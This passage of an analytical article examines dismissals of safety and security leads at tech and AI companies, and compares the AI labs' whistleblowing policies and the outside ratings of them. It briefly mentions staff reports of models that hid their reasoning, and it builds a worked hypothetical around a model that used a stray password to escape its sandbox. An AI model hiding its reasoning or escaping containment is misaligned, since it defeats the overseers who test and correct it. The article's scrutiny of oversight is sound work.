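The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but so far it hasn't. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, under OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors, METR will carry out two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards).

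But the agreements restrict the informal contact that got Korbak and Balesni into trouble. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to an NPR report copied in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

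With a list of approved contacts, staff at least know what they are allowed to do, which is part of what the three had asked for. But the list also prevents a nervous employee from quietly raising a concern with Apollo. Anthropic gave METR broader access in October, including its internal tools and office space, and told employees to share information with it. Anthropic also excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks, so OpenAI isn't the only lab to protect the kind of information at the centre of this dispute.

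Korbak says former colleagues told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. His account is second-hand, and he has an interest in showing that the dismissals did harm. Mowshowitz noticed that current OpenAI staff made no public comment on the case, though they may have kept quiet because they didn't know the facts.

In late November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that unreleased models were too dangerous to release, and some of Axios' sources described models that hid their reasoning, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The dismissals hadn't silenced everyone. But Axios did not name the employees, and a company can investigate an anonymous warning to a reporter less easily than a named one to its own safety team or to METR.

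## Cases at other companies, including those taken to court

Former leads at several other companies have taken their cases to court or to regulators. In the dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers, neither side has yet had to show its evidence to a judge.

A lawsuit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff says what happened and which laws the defendant broke. Reporters usually reduce it to a few paragraphs and tend to leave out the details that would help an outsider judge it.

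### What a complaint adds to a press report

Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025. His 115-page complaint is reproduced in Frank on Fraud's *WhatsApp Security Chief Says Up To 500,000 Accounts Compromised Daily* (2025).

In his complaint, Baig says he warned his managers for years. He dates the main warnings, names many of the people who received them and often quotes their replies. For example, he says that on 26 September 2022 a manager, Suren Verma, called him about a document Baig had written and described it as "the worst doc I have seen in my life". Meta can check whether there was a call that day, and Verma can confirm or deny the remark under oath. The company would have much less to disprove if Baig had only made a general accusation of threats from bosses.

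The detail also makes weak points easier to find. The figure of 500,000 accounts, for instance, is an estimate. Baig's team had built a feature for recovering stolen accounts, and WhatsApp had launched it to 5% of users. It was recovering about 25,000 accounts a day, and Baig scaled that up to all users. His estimate is right only if the 5% were typical and nearly every recovery followed a real theft.

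Baig's lawyers also wrote that Meta dismissed him less than two months after he told Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, that he had gone to a regulator. By their own dates, the gap was 68 days. The error hardly matters to the case, but Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* repeated it.

A lawyer normally has to sign a complaint in a US federal court, and a judge can penalise lawyers who make factual claims without reasonable grounds, which discourages outright invention. But plaintiffs don't usually swear that a complaint is true, and companies generally can't sue them for defamation over its contents. Their lawyers also choose which facts to include, so unflattering ones, such as a plaintiff having shouted at colleagues, would probably come from the company.

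A complaint gives one side's case, and early rulings don't test whether it is true. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a suit at the start, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The allegations are tested later, in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and witnesses answer questions under oath. Many cases settle before trial, so the public may never see most of that evidence.

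### Attaullah Baig at WhatsApp

The cases at WhatsApp and Twitter, whose security head lost his job in 2022, are useful comparisons even though neither company is a frontier lab. Security leads there, like those at the labs, had to warn executives who controlled their budgets and jobs.

Meta and Baig disagree even about what his job was. Meta told SecurityWeek that he was a software engineering manager, not a security chief. According to Bloomberg Government, his lawyer produced emails in which Meta employees called him head of security. Many companies give people both a formal grade and a working title, so each side may have evidence for its version. Baig says he briefed about ten senior executives in October 2022, including Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp. If he did, he was senior enough, whatever his title, for his warnings to reach people who could act on them.

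Baig says that soon after he joined in 2021, a test with Meta's central security team found that about 1,500 engineers could copy users' personal data without leaving a trace. OpenAI's employees had a similar complaint, that too many people could read the company's code. In September 2022, Baig listed six failures in a document Cathcart had requested. Among other things, he wrote that WhatsApp had no full list of the data it collected, no system for monitoring who looked at it and no team watching for breaches around the clock.

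He wrote to Zuckerberg and Meta's general counsel in January 2024. That November he complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, and a week later he told Zuckerberg about the complaint. On 17 January 2025 he filed a retaliation complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a US labour agency. Meta gave him notice on 10 February, citing poor performance.

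Meta dismissed Baig 24 days, 68 days, 29 months or more than three years after he raised concerns, depending on which warning is counted. The two shortest intervals may be the least informative, although they look worst for Meta. The dismissal was part of a round of performance-based layoffs that Zuckerberg had announced on 14 January, three days before the OSHA complaint. Baig's managers had rated him below expectations the previous August, so he might have lost his job even if he had never gone to a regulator.

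In June 2022, Baig's supervisor, Pinaki Mukerji, praised his "extreme focus and clarity". On 29 September, three days after Verma's call, Mukerji told him he was not performing well. In November the two managers gave him a formal warning for disrespectful behaviour. Baig had shared the document on 8 September, so his managers may have had three weeks to read it rather than three days. Even so, their opinion of him seems to have fallen quickly.

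Meta can reply that people from several teams complained about Baig, and that he had similar reviews under two supervisors. He says the managers refused to give examples, and that someone in human resources admitted to him that the feedback was "generic and not actionable". One specific rebuke was for asking the payments team, during a risk assessment, "Do you understand the risks here?" That could be a normal question for a security lead or a contemptuous one, depending on how he said it.

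It is hard to judge any of these leads by how well they get on with others, because a lead will attract complaints for repeatedly finding faults in other teams' work as well as for being unpleasant to work with. Baig says that colleagues wrote more than forty pages of mostly positive feedback on him for his review in early 2023. Meta should have those pages, and they would show whether the complaints came mainly from teams he had criticised.

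Some of what he alleges would be a governance problem even if Meta had good grounds to dismiss him. He says Verma told him in March 2023 not to put in writing that WhatsApp was breaking a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) privacy order. Verma, he says, was worried that such statements could come out in a lawsuit. The next month, he says, Mukerji told him to discuss the order only with a particular company lawyer. Engineers can misjudge the law, so companies have good reason to send legal questions to lawyers. But if Baig could not write down a suspected breach or discuss it with anyone but that lawyer, senior managers would have been much less likely to hear of it.

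Officials have not settled the dispute. SecurityWeek saw documents from Meta that appear to show OSHA found no retaliation, but Baig's lawyers wrote that the agency had not reached a final decision when he sued. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit in March 2026 but allowed him to try again. She found that he had not adequately alleged that he reported the kinds of violation the law covers. She did not decide whether WhatsApp was secure or why Meta dismissed him.

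According to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*, Meta argued in October that the fourth version of Baig's complaint still didn't show that the managers responsible knew of the reports the law protects. On 27 November the court let the retaliation claim proceed against Meta and three executives. *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the judge found it plausible that they knew or suspected that Baig had made such reports. Unless the case settles first, Meta may now have to produce the reviews and messages behind the dismissal.

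### Peiter Zatko at Twitter

When Baig briefed WhatsApp's executives in October 2022, he says, one of them asked whether the company would face the same consequences as "Mudge at Twitter". Mudge is the hacker name of Peiter Zatko, who ran Twitter's security from November 2020 to January 2022.

Zatko says he tried to warn Twitter's risk committee in January 2022 that executives were ignoring security flaws. Parag Agrawal, the chief executive, fired him two weeks later, according to NPR (2022). In July, Zatko complained to the SEC, the FTC and the Department of Justice. The Associated Press reports that he accused Twitter of breaking a 2010 settlement with the FTC by falsely claiming it had a strong security plan. He also accused Twitter of deceiving its own board, according to Whistleblower Network News.

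Twitter said it had fired him for "ineffective leadership and poor performance" and called his account a "false narrative", Good Morning America reports. A recent change of chief executive could also explain the timing. Agrawal had held the job for less than two months, and new chief executives often replace people their predecessors hired.

The accusation about the board is the most serious for Twitter's governance. Directors rely on a security lead partly because they can't inspect the systems themselves. If executives gave the directors false assurances and then fired the person who tried to correct those assurances, the board lost its main way of learning that they were false. Comparing the papers the directors received with Twitter's internal security data would show whether the assurances were false, but not why Agrawal fired Zatko.

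No court has tested either account of the dismissal. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Twitter had agreed in June to pay Zatko about $7 million, on terms that barred him from speaking publicly about his time there but let him talk to regulators and Congress. He testified to the Senate in September. Companies settle for many reasons, including legal costs and disputes over unpaid stock, so the payment is not an admission. If he had not gone to the regulators, outsiders might have known only that a new chief executive had replaced his head of security.

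### Robert Gruendel at Figure AI

Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, isn't a frontier lab either, but like the labs it is trying to bring a new AI product to market quickly. Robert Gruendel was its head of product safety until September 2025. In a complaint filed on 21 November, he says Figure dismissed several of his safety concerns because it was rushing to market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

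Gruendel says he told Brett Adcock, Figure AI's chief executive, and Kyle Edelberg, its chief engineer, that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. One had already cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction, according to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*. OODA Loop's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* reports that Gruendel's lawyers say the company fired him days after his most direct and documented complaints.

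A gap of only days is much shorter than in most of these cases. The timing matters most if those complaints were blunter than his earlier ones. The documents he mentions should show whether they were.

Gruendel says Figure attributed his dismissal to a vague change of business direction. Figure has since said that he performed poorly and that it will discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Managers often give a gentle reason in a dismissal meeting, so the new explanation isn't proof of a pretext. Whether Figure filled the post, and with what powers, would help show which reason was real, because a company would normally replace a poor performer but may no longer need a head of product safety after changing direction.

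Gruendel also says he prepared a safety plan for two prospective investors and warned executives not to downgrade it. He alleges that Figure gutted the plan in the month it closed a large investment round. That allegation is easier to check than anyone's motives, because lawyers can compare the plan the investors saw with the one the company followed. Gruendel has asked for a jury trial, and there appears to be no reported ruling on his claims.

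### Devin Kim at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, is a frontier lab, and one former manager has sued it. Devin Kim, an engineer, joined in 2024 and rose to a leadership post within months, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. He says he complained repeatedly that xAI wasn't giving safety enough priority, particularly for its chatbot, Grok. His supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety.

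Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored those instructions. If so, the problem lay between the chief executive and a senior deputy, and the dismissal could have stopped the warning from reaching Musk. That explanation would be much weaker if someone else gave much the same presentation a week later. Messages from Musk about testing would also show whether Ba was defying him or had correctly understood that Musk cared more about speed.

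Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court in June 2026, in a complaint filed by his lawyers (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX*, 2026). Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, so there was no company account to compare with his when the suit became public. He filed three days before SpaceX's planned stock-market listing, when bad publicity would have put the most pressure on the company to settle. The timing doesn't show how strong his case is, because a plaintiff would have reason to file that week either way.

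The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, had named Kim its president the week before. His new job suggests that he cares about those risks, but it doesn't help show why Ba fired him.

### Google's two Ethical AI leads

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a Google team that studied how AI systems can harm people, for example through bias. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology later used in ChatGPT. They warned about the energy the models use, the prejudices in their training data and how easily fluent text can mislead readers.

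A Google vice-president told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. Gebru replied that she would arrange a date to leave unless Google met certain conditions, including explaining who had reviewed the paper and how. She also sent a message to an internal group for women and their allies, criticising how Google treated them. In early December Google told her that it accepted her resignation and that she would leave immediately because of the message. Gebru says Google fired her. Her offer to leave was conditional and for a later date, so her exit was closer to a removal than a resignation.

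Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said Gebru had submitted it for review a day before the deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks. Her colleagues replied that Google enforced the two-week rule unevenly. Google's records of when it approved other papers could settle that point, but not whether the paper was good enough, since reviewers often disagree about quality.

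Google locked Mitchell out of her account in January 2021 and fired her in February, about 11 weeks after Gebru left. It said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Axios reported that she had used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and speak up about Gebru's dismissal.

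These accounts are compatible. An employee who collects evidence against her employer may well break a security rule, and the rule may exist for good reasons. There would be more reason to suspect Google if it usually only warned employees who copied similar files. Neither Gebru nor Mitchell appears to have sued, so no judge has ordered Google to hand over records of how it handled similar cases.

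Google reviewed Gebru's exit and changed its procedures for such departures, but it did not publish the findings. The day before it fired Mitchell, it put Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering, in charge of its work on responsible AI. Croak was more senior than either Gebru or Mitchell, so Google didn't simply downgrade the work. The original dispute was over a research paper, so the case is better evidence about whether staff could publish unwelcome findings than about whether they could delay a product.

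### Two resignations at Anthropic

Two people who left Anthropic in 2026 gave public warnings, but there are no reports that the company removed either of them. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, resigned in February. In a public letter, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI and other crises, and that at Anthropic he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to "truly let our values govern our actions".

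Sharma's criticism of Anthropic is mild and general, and describes a difficulty that many conscientious people have at work. Leike's complaint about computing power at OpenAI was more specific. Sharma's letter would be much stronger evidence about how Anthropic is run if it had described a particular decision in which the company put its values aside.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher rather than a lead, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which suggests he meant it. But someone who thinks AI is that dangerous might leave even a lab that took every warning seriously, because the lab would still be building AI.

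Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and its leaders may be more willing than most to listen to safety staff. But the company is younger than OpenAI, so there has been less time for a quarrel to end in a dismissal.

### The companies compared

Figure, Meta and Twitter all publicly blamed poor performance. Outsiders find this hard to check, because a lead's reviews often come from the managers whose decisions the lead has criticised. Google accused Mitchell of breaking rules, and OpenAI accused its three researchers of the same. There may be logs or messages to check those claims against. Either kind of reason can be a pretext, but a false claim about a broken rule is usually easier to expose.

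| Lead | Warning | Time before removal | Company's reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp | Poor control of users' data; stolen accounts | 24 days after his OSHA complaint; 29 months after his written warning to executives | Poor performance | A judge let the retaliation claim proceed in November 2026 |
| Peiter Zatko, Twitter | Executives were ignoring security flaws | Two weeks after he tried to warn the risk committee | Ineffective leadership and poor performance | Reported settlement in 2022; complaints to three federal agencies |
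| Robert Gruendel, Figure AI | Robots could seriously injure people | Days | A change of business direction, by his account; later, poor performance | Suit filed in November 2025; no reported ruling |
| Devin Kim, xAI | Too little priority for safety, especially with Grok | Just before a safety presentation | None when the suit became public | Suit filed in June 2026 |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Risks of large language models | Days after she objected to withdrawing the paper | It accepted her resignation and objected to a message she had sent | No known suit |
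| Margaret Mitchell, Google | Criticised Gebru's dismissal | About 11 weeks after Gebru left | Took confidential documents and private data | No known suit |

Outsiders can't rank the companies by counting these cases. Meta and Google have far more employees than the specialist labs, so they would have more disputes even if they treated people equally well. OpenAI gets closer press coverage than most of its rivals, so reporters are more likely to hear about a dispute there.

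### Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams

There are no public reports of Google DeepMind, or Meta in its AI teams, removing a safety or security lead after a warning. Baig worked on WhatsApp. Gebru and Mitchell worked in Google's own research division before Google merged part of it with DeepMind in 2023.

The lack of reports is weak evidence in these labs' favour. In the earlier invented example, a lead had a 10% chance per year of a suspicious dismissal at a lab that suppresses warnings and a 2% chance at other labs. Suppose an outsider follows five leads at one lab for two years and would hear of every suspicious dismissal. If she hears of none, the probability she assigns to the lab suppressing warnings should fall from 30% to about 15%. If only one in four such dismissals becomes public, it should fall only to about 26%.

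The one-in-four figure is also invented, but confidential settlements keep some cases hidden. Many US employers have staff agree to private arbitration, where a dispute can end without a public complaint.

A lab can also avoid such dismissals without listening to anyone. Managers may ignore a lead's warnings but leave the lead in place, particularly if the post carries little power. Or employees may be too frightened to give warnings, so management has nobody to punish for them. An outsider who looked only at dismissals could not tell either lab from one where people speak up and executives act on what they hear.

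## How concerns are meant to travel inside the labs

A lab's rules for raising concerns are one way to tell whether it listens to its staff or merely avoids dismissing them. OpenAI published its rules in October 2024, after an outcry over exit agreements that stopped former employees from criticising it. Anthropic published part of its own in December 2025. California has required some AI companies to run an anonymous reporting channel since the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still had not published a full policy by the middle of that year.

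### A stray password at OpenAI

In the earlier example, a researcher's model used a stray password to get out of its sandbox in one run out of two hundred. Suppose that, two weeks before launch, the lead for cybersecurity risk has blamed the run on a faulty test, but the researcher still thinks it matters.

Under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026), someone raising a concern first has to work out whether it is about misconduct, which OpenAI investigates, or AI safety, which OpenAI only reviews. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or putting people's health and safety at risk in the workplace. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

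OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but counts an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct. Her case could be either, because she knows that the lead set the run aside but not whether the lead did so honestly.

An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to their manager, human resources, the legal team, the Compliance team or the company's security investigators. They can also use the Integrity Line, a hotline that has taken anonymous reports since April 2024, according to OpenAI's introduction to its reporting policy (2026). OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigator, who collects documents, interviews the people involved and takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. The employee gets an update within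 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances.

OpenAI would prefer employees to raise safety concerns first in the ordinary discussions that surround a launch, though they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then consults experts on the subject. It has to find out whether the right people are making the decision and whether they have enough information, but it doesn't have to establish whether the model is dangerous. If it is satisfied on both points, it can leave the matter there. Otherwise, it can send the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

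OpenAI sets no deadline for this review, but promises to tell her when it is over and to share the outcome "to the extent appropriate". Her report doesn't pause the launch, so the model could be on sale before Compliance has finished. Even the 30-day update for misconduct would come too late for her.

Labs have sensible reasons to handle safety concerns less formally than misconduct complaints. Experts often disagree honestly about risk, and a formal investigation would turn a technical argument into an accusation against the lead. Compliance staff also can't judge a model's hacking ability by themselves. But this means an employee gets firmer guarantees when she reports a colleague's expenses than when she reports that a model escaped its sandbox.

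The policy is also less clear about whom to keep out of a safety review. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct case, but it describes no such check for safety concerns. The obvious expert to consult about an odd hacking test is the lead who dismissed it. Compliance could ask someone else, but only if it noticed the conflict.

How OpenAI protects the identity of someone who raises a concern depends partly on where she works. In the EU, it will not reveal her identity to anyone except authorised staff without her consent, unless the law requires it. Elsewhere, it generally promises to share her details only with people who need to know them.

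She may also report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI. The company's examples include federal regulators, Congress and California's attorney general, but not research groups such as METR. OpenAI lists the unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as an example of misconduct. That appears to cover the Signal chats between Ryan Greenblatt and two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026. The rule was in writing by January, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI enforced it against people outside the safety teams.

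### Who can stop the launch

If Compliance sends the password run to the Safety Advisory Group, the group receives it as a flagged problem. It might have learned of the run anyway from the test results, but only as one line in a long report. The group can still only make a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

The Safety and Security Committee has more power. When OpenAI made the committee independent of Altman in September 2024, it said the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. So the researcher's concern could in principle delay the launch, but only if compliance chooses to send it to the committee and it arrives in time.

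An employee who disagrees with that decision has no stated right to take the concern to the committee herself, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to report a danger.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. This would help if the group were willing to block launches, but members who depend on the chief executive for reappointment might rarely do so. An objector might be better off with a way to reach the committee, which can already delay a release.

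### The same report at Anthropic

Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rulebook for severe risks, and leaves other wrongdoing to policies that Anthropic had not made public, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The researcher would therefore have to say which commitment Anthropic had broken, and one odd run probably doesn't break any. She would have a much clearer case if Anthropic then published a risk report stating that no model had ever left its sandbox.

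When Anthropic softens its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), employees lose grounds for some complaints. The Future of Life Institute counts Anthropic among four companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold. Employees could have reported a breach of Anthropic's old pledge, but they can't report the company for breaking a commitment that no longer applies.

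For concerns that fall short of a breach, Anthropic has an internal forum for suggesting safety improvements and an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use of its services, according to its *Voluntary Commitments*. An update published in March 2026 also lets employees ask informally whether something might violate the RSP, according to the company's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The researcher could use this to find out whether her concern might be a violation without accusing anyone.

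At Anthropic, formal reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In December 2025 this was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. Employees can report anonymously through software from an outside company, NAVEX. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president instead.

Anthropic appears to promise little about how quickly it will respond to concerns. The Future of Life Institute gave it no points for acknowledging reports within a week, updating the people who file them within three months, or offering a right of appeal. The institute gave Anthropic full marks for having investigators with enough independence, expertise and resources, and for letting them exchange messages with people who report anonymously.

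The two labs have made different trade-offs. A Responsible Scaling Officer with Kaplan's background could understand at once why the researcher's log matters, and would be senior enough to argue for a delay the same day. OpenAI's Compliance team would need someone to explain the log, but it has less reason to want the model out on time. Anthropic's arrangement looks better if the danger is that nobody important understands the warning, but OpenAI's may be safer if important people understand it and prefer to launch, as long as Compliance is willing to take the warning to someone above them.

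Anthropic's executives can stop a launch, and since April 2026 the RSP has stated explicitly that the company may pause development whenever it sees fit. Later that month, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. The Trust must approve the reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. None of these changes lets the Trust halt a release outside the special case in which Anthropic already needs its approval.

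The Trust's main power is indirect. Anthropic set it up to choose a majority of the company's directors, which could matter a great deal over several years. It would do little for a researcher with two weeks left, unless a director or trustee heard about the password and was prepared to object at once.

### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish

Outsiders can't trace the password this way at the other three labs. In January 2026, AIWI reported that none of them had published its whistleblowing policy. Without a published policy, a job applicant can't compare the labs' rules, and a reporter covering a dismissal can't check whether the company followed its own. An unpublished policy may still protect employees, who can presumably read it.

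Google publishes its code of conduct, but much of what outsiders know about its whistleblowing system comes from its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute could not work out which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives.

The institute based its assessment of Meta on a public harassment policy and the company's survey answers. It thought the written protections were reasonable but criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting her memoir or disparaging Meta, and each breach carries a $50,000 fine. A safety lead at Meta deciding whether to speak up may well have heard about the fines, even though the memoir isn't about AI safety.

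xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had an unpublished policy that applied only to its own employees. It then failed to answer the institute's 2026 survey. The institute also found no procedure connecting a breach of xAI's risk thresholds to a decision about whether to release the model. This makes Devin Kim's case harder to assess, because nobody outside xAI can look up what route he had besides his planned presentation to company leaders.

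### When the safety lead is the one complaining

These procedures work best for fairly junior staff whose warnings have stalled before reaching senior management. A safety lead is usually one of the people who receive such warnings, so she has fewer people to report her own to.

Suppose the head of safety at OpenAI hears about the password, takes it seriously, argues for a delay at the launch meeting and loses. She then reports a safety concern to Compliance, which asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They did, because she was at the meeting and gave them that information. Arguing harder for the delay would only have made it easier for Compliance to conclude that the process worked.

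Compliance could still ask experts whether the decision was bad, but most of the company's experts on the subject work for her or for the executive who overruled her. It could also send the matter to the Safety Advisory Group, which may already have considered it. The remaining option is the board's committee, and Compliance would have to decide that a dispute between two senior executives was worth the directors' time.

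Anonymity won't do much to protect a safety or security lead who reports a concern. OpenAI says it can't use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify a reporter, but if seven people attended the launch meeting and only one of them argued for a delay, colleagues can work out who made the report without it.

A lead could also write directly to a board member, which the policy neither lists as a channel nor forbids. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him an official warning for sending his security memo to board members. The current policy defines retaliation to include any action meant to discourage people from raising concerns in good faith, which could cover a warning like that. But a lead who has heard his story may not want to test whether the policy would protect her.

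The definition covers demotion and "reducing your responsibilities" as well as dismissal, so it could also apply if OpenAI responded to her complaint with a reorganisation that removed most of her job. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and the dispute would probably begin with that exclusion. A lead who has just fought her boss over a launch is likely to get a poor review for teamwork, and the boss may sincerely believe it.

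The same problem affects security leads. At OpenAI, the security team is one of the groups that investigate misconduct. If an employee complains that the chief information security officer ignored a warning, OpenAI's conflict-of-interest check has to keep his team off the case. If he makes the complaint himself, investigators who report to him can hardly judge it independently, so it would have to go to people who may know much less about security.

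At Anthropic, fewer leads would face this difficulty, because someone who runs a safeguards team can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer himself would still face it. If he thinks the chief executive is breaking the RSP, the normal channel is to report to himself, and the route to the president, which is for complaints about him, doesn't cover complaints he makes. The president is also an executive who may want the launch.

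A founder in that post may be harder to remove than a manager hired from outside, and can probably reach a director without asking permission. But he may also share the ambitions of the people he is meant to check. He could also urge the Trust to request an outside review of a risk report, which would put his objection before people who don't work for the chief executive. That depends on whether he can talk candidly to the trustees and whether they are willing to act on one executive's word against another's.

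### How outside groups score the policies

The Future of Life Institute scores each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, using international standards and some additions specific to AI. It groups the items under five headings and averages the five results. When it finds no information, it gives a 0. The table shows the five US labs from the July 2026 edition, which covers evidence up to 3 June. The institute rates Google as a whole.

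| Company | Reporting channels | Protection from retaliation | Investigations | Oversight of the system | AI-specific provisions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 5.7 |
| Google | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The gap between xAI and the rest is large enough to be meaningful, although part of it may reflect how little xAI discloses. The order of the top three is much less certain. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for two-way communication with anonymous reporters, yet OpenAI's policy describes such communication through its Integrity Line. A 10 on that item would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6.

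Another correction would lower OpenAI's overall score from 5.4 to about 4.6. OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging reports quickly and giving timely feedback, but it promises these only to people who report misconduct. For someone with a safety concern, both scores should arguably be 0. A reader who cares mainly about catastrophic risk could therefore use the institute's method to put OpenAI a full point below Anthropic.

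Google's score needs the most caution because it rests on the company's survey answers. The institute says it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a separate evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands placed Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three. The two evaluations give different impressions of Google, though they may have covered different offices and different evidence.

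AIWI compared OpenAI's 2024 policy with the EU's whistleblowing directive and with best-practice principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption group. Lawyers, campaigners and academics contributed, including Wim Vandekerckhove, who convened the group that developed the international standard for whistleblowing systems. AIWI then sent OpenAI 13 recommendations.

AIWI judged that OpenAI's new policy, published in January 2026, at least partly met eight of these, including three of the five most important, and called it the most comprehensive from any frontier lab. OpenAI said it had started the revision before seeing the recommendations, so AIWI may not have caused the changes.

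AIWI also found gaps that match the problems the researcher and the head of safety faced. It could not tell how independent Compliance is from the executives and the legal team. It found no way to appeal and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. It warned that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding beyond what the law already requires.

The Future of Life Institute and AIWI assessments disagree about whether OpenAI has a separate channel for complaints about senior leaders. The Institute gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for having one, and the company may have described it in its survey answers. An employee who has read only the policy would be right to side with AIWI, because the policy mentions conflict checks and a possible notice to the board's Audit Committee but describes no such channel. Anthropic scored 0 on the same item despite its route to the president,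 perhaps because the president is not a committee of directors.

The two groups also look at conduct. The institute asked a panel of experts to grade each company's governance and accountability, including how it had treated people who spoke up. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The evidence on OpenAI included Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal. The Hugging Face attack and the dismissal of the three safety researchers came too late to be included, so the C may already be out of date.

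### Whether the channels work

Because a lab can have an excellent policy that nobody uses, AIWI distinguishes between publishing the policy and publishing evidence of what happens under it, such as how many reports came in, how many were anonymous, what the company did about them and how many of the people who made them have since left. It found no frontier lab that publishes such figures. The Future of Life Institute similarly gave all nine companies in its index a 0 for measuring whether their reporting systems are effective.

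Elsewhere, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics about whistleblowing cases. Anthropic has gone slightly further than its rivals by committing to monitor and review how well it follows its own whistleblowing policy. AIWI also says Anthropic informally shared some information on the use of its channel for a review with METR. Regular public figures would be more useful, because the company couldn't choose to share them only in good years.

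Even then, the figures would need careful interpretation, because the number of reports could reflect how many problems a lab has or how safe its staff feel using the channel.

Outsiders would learn more from what happened to the people who reported concerns, though not quickly. Suppose a lab announced that 40 employees had used its safety channel and that 10 of them had left within a year. If the lab normally loses 18% of its staff a year, about the rate implied by OpenAI's retention figure, around seven of the 40 would have left anyway. Ten or more would leave by chance about one time in six. Showing that people had lost their jobs because they reported a concern would take several years of figures or a much bigger gap.

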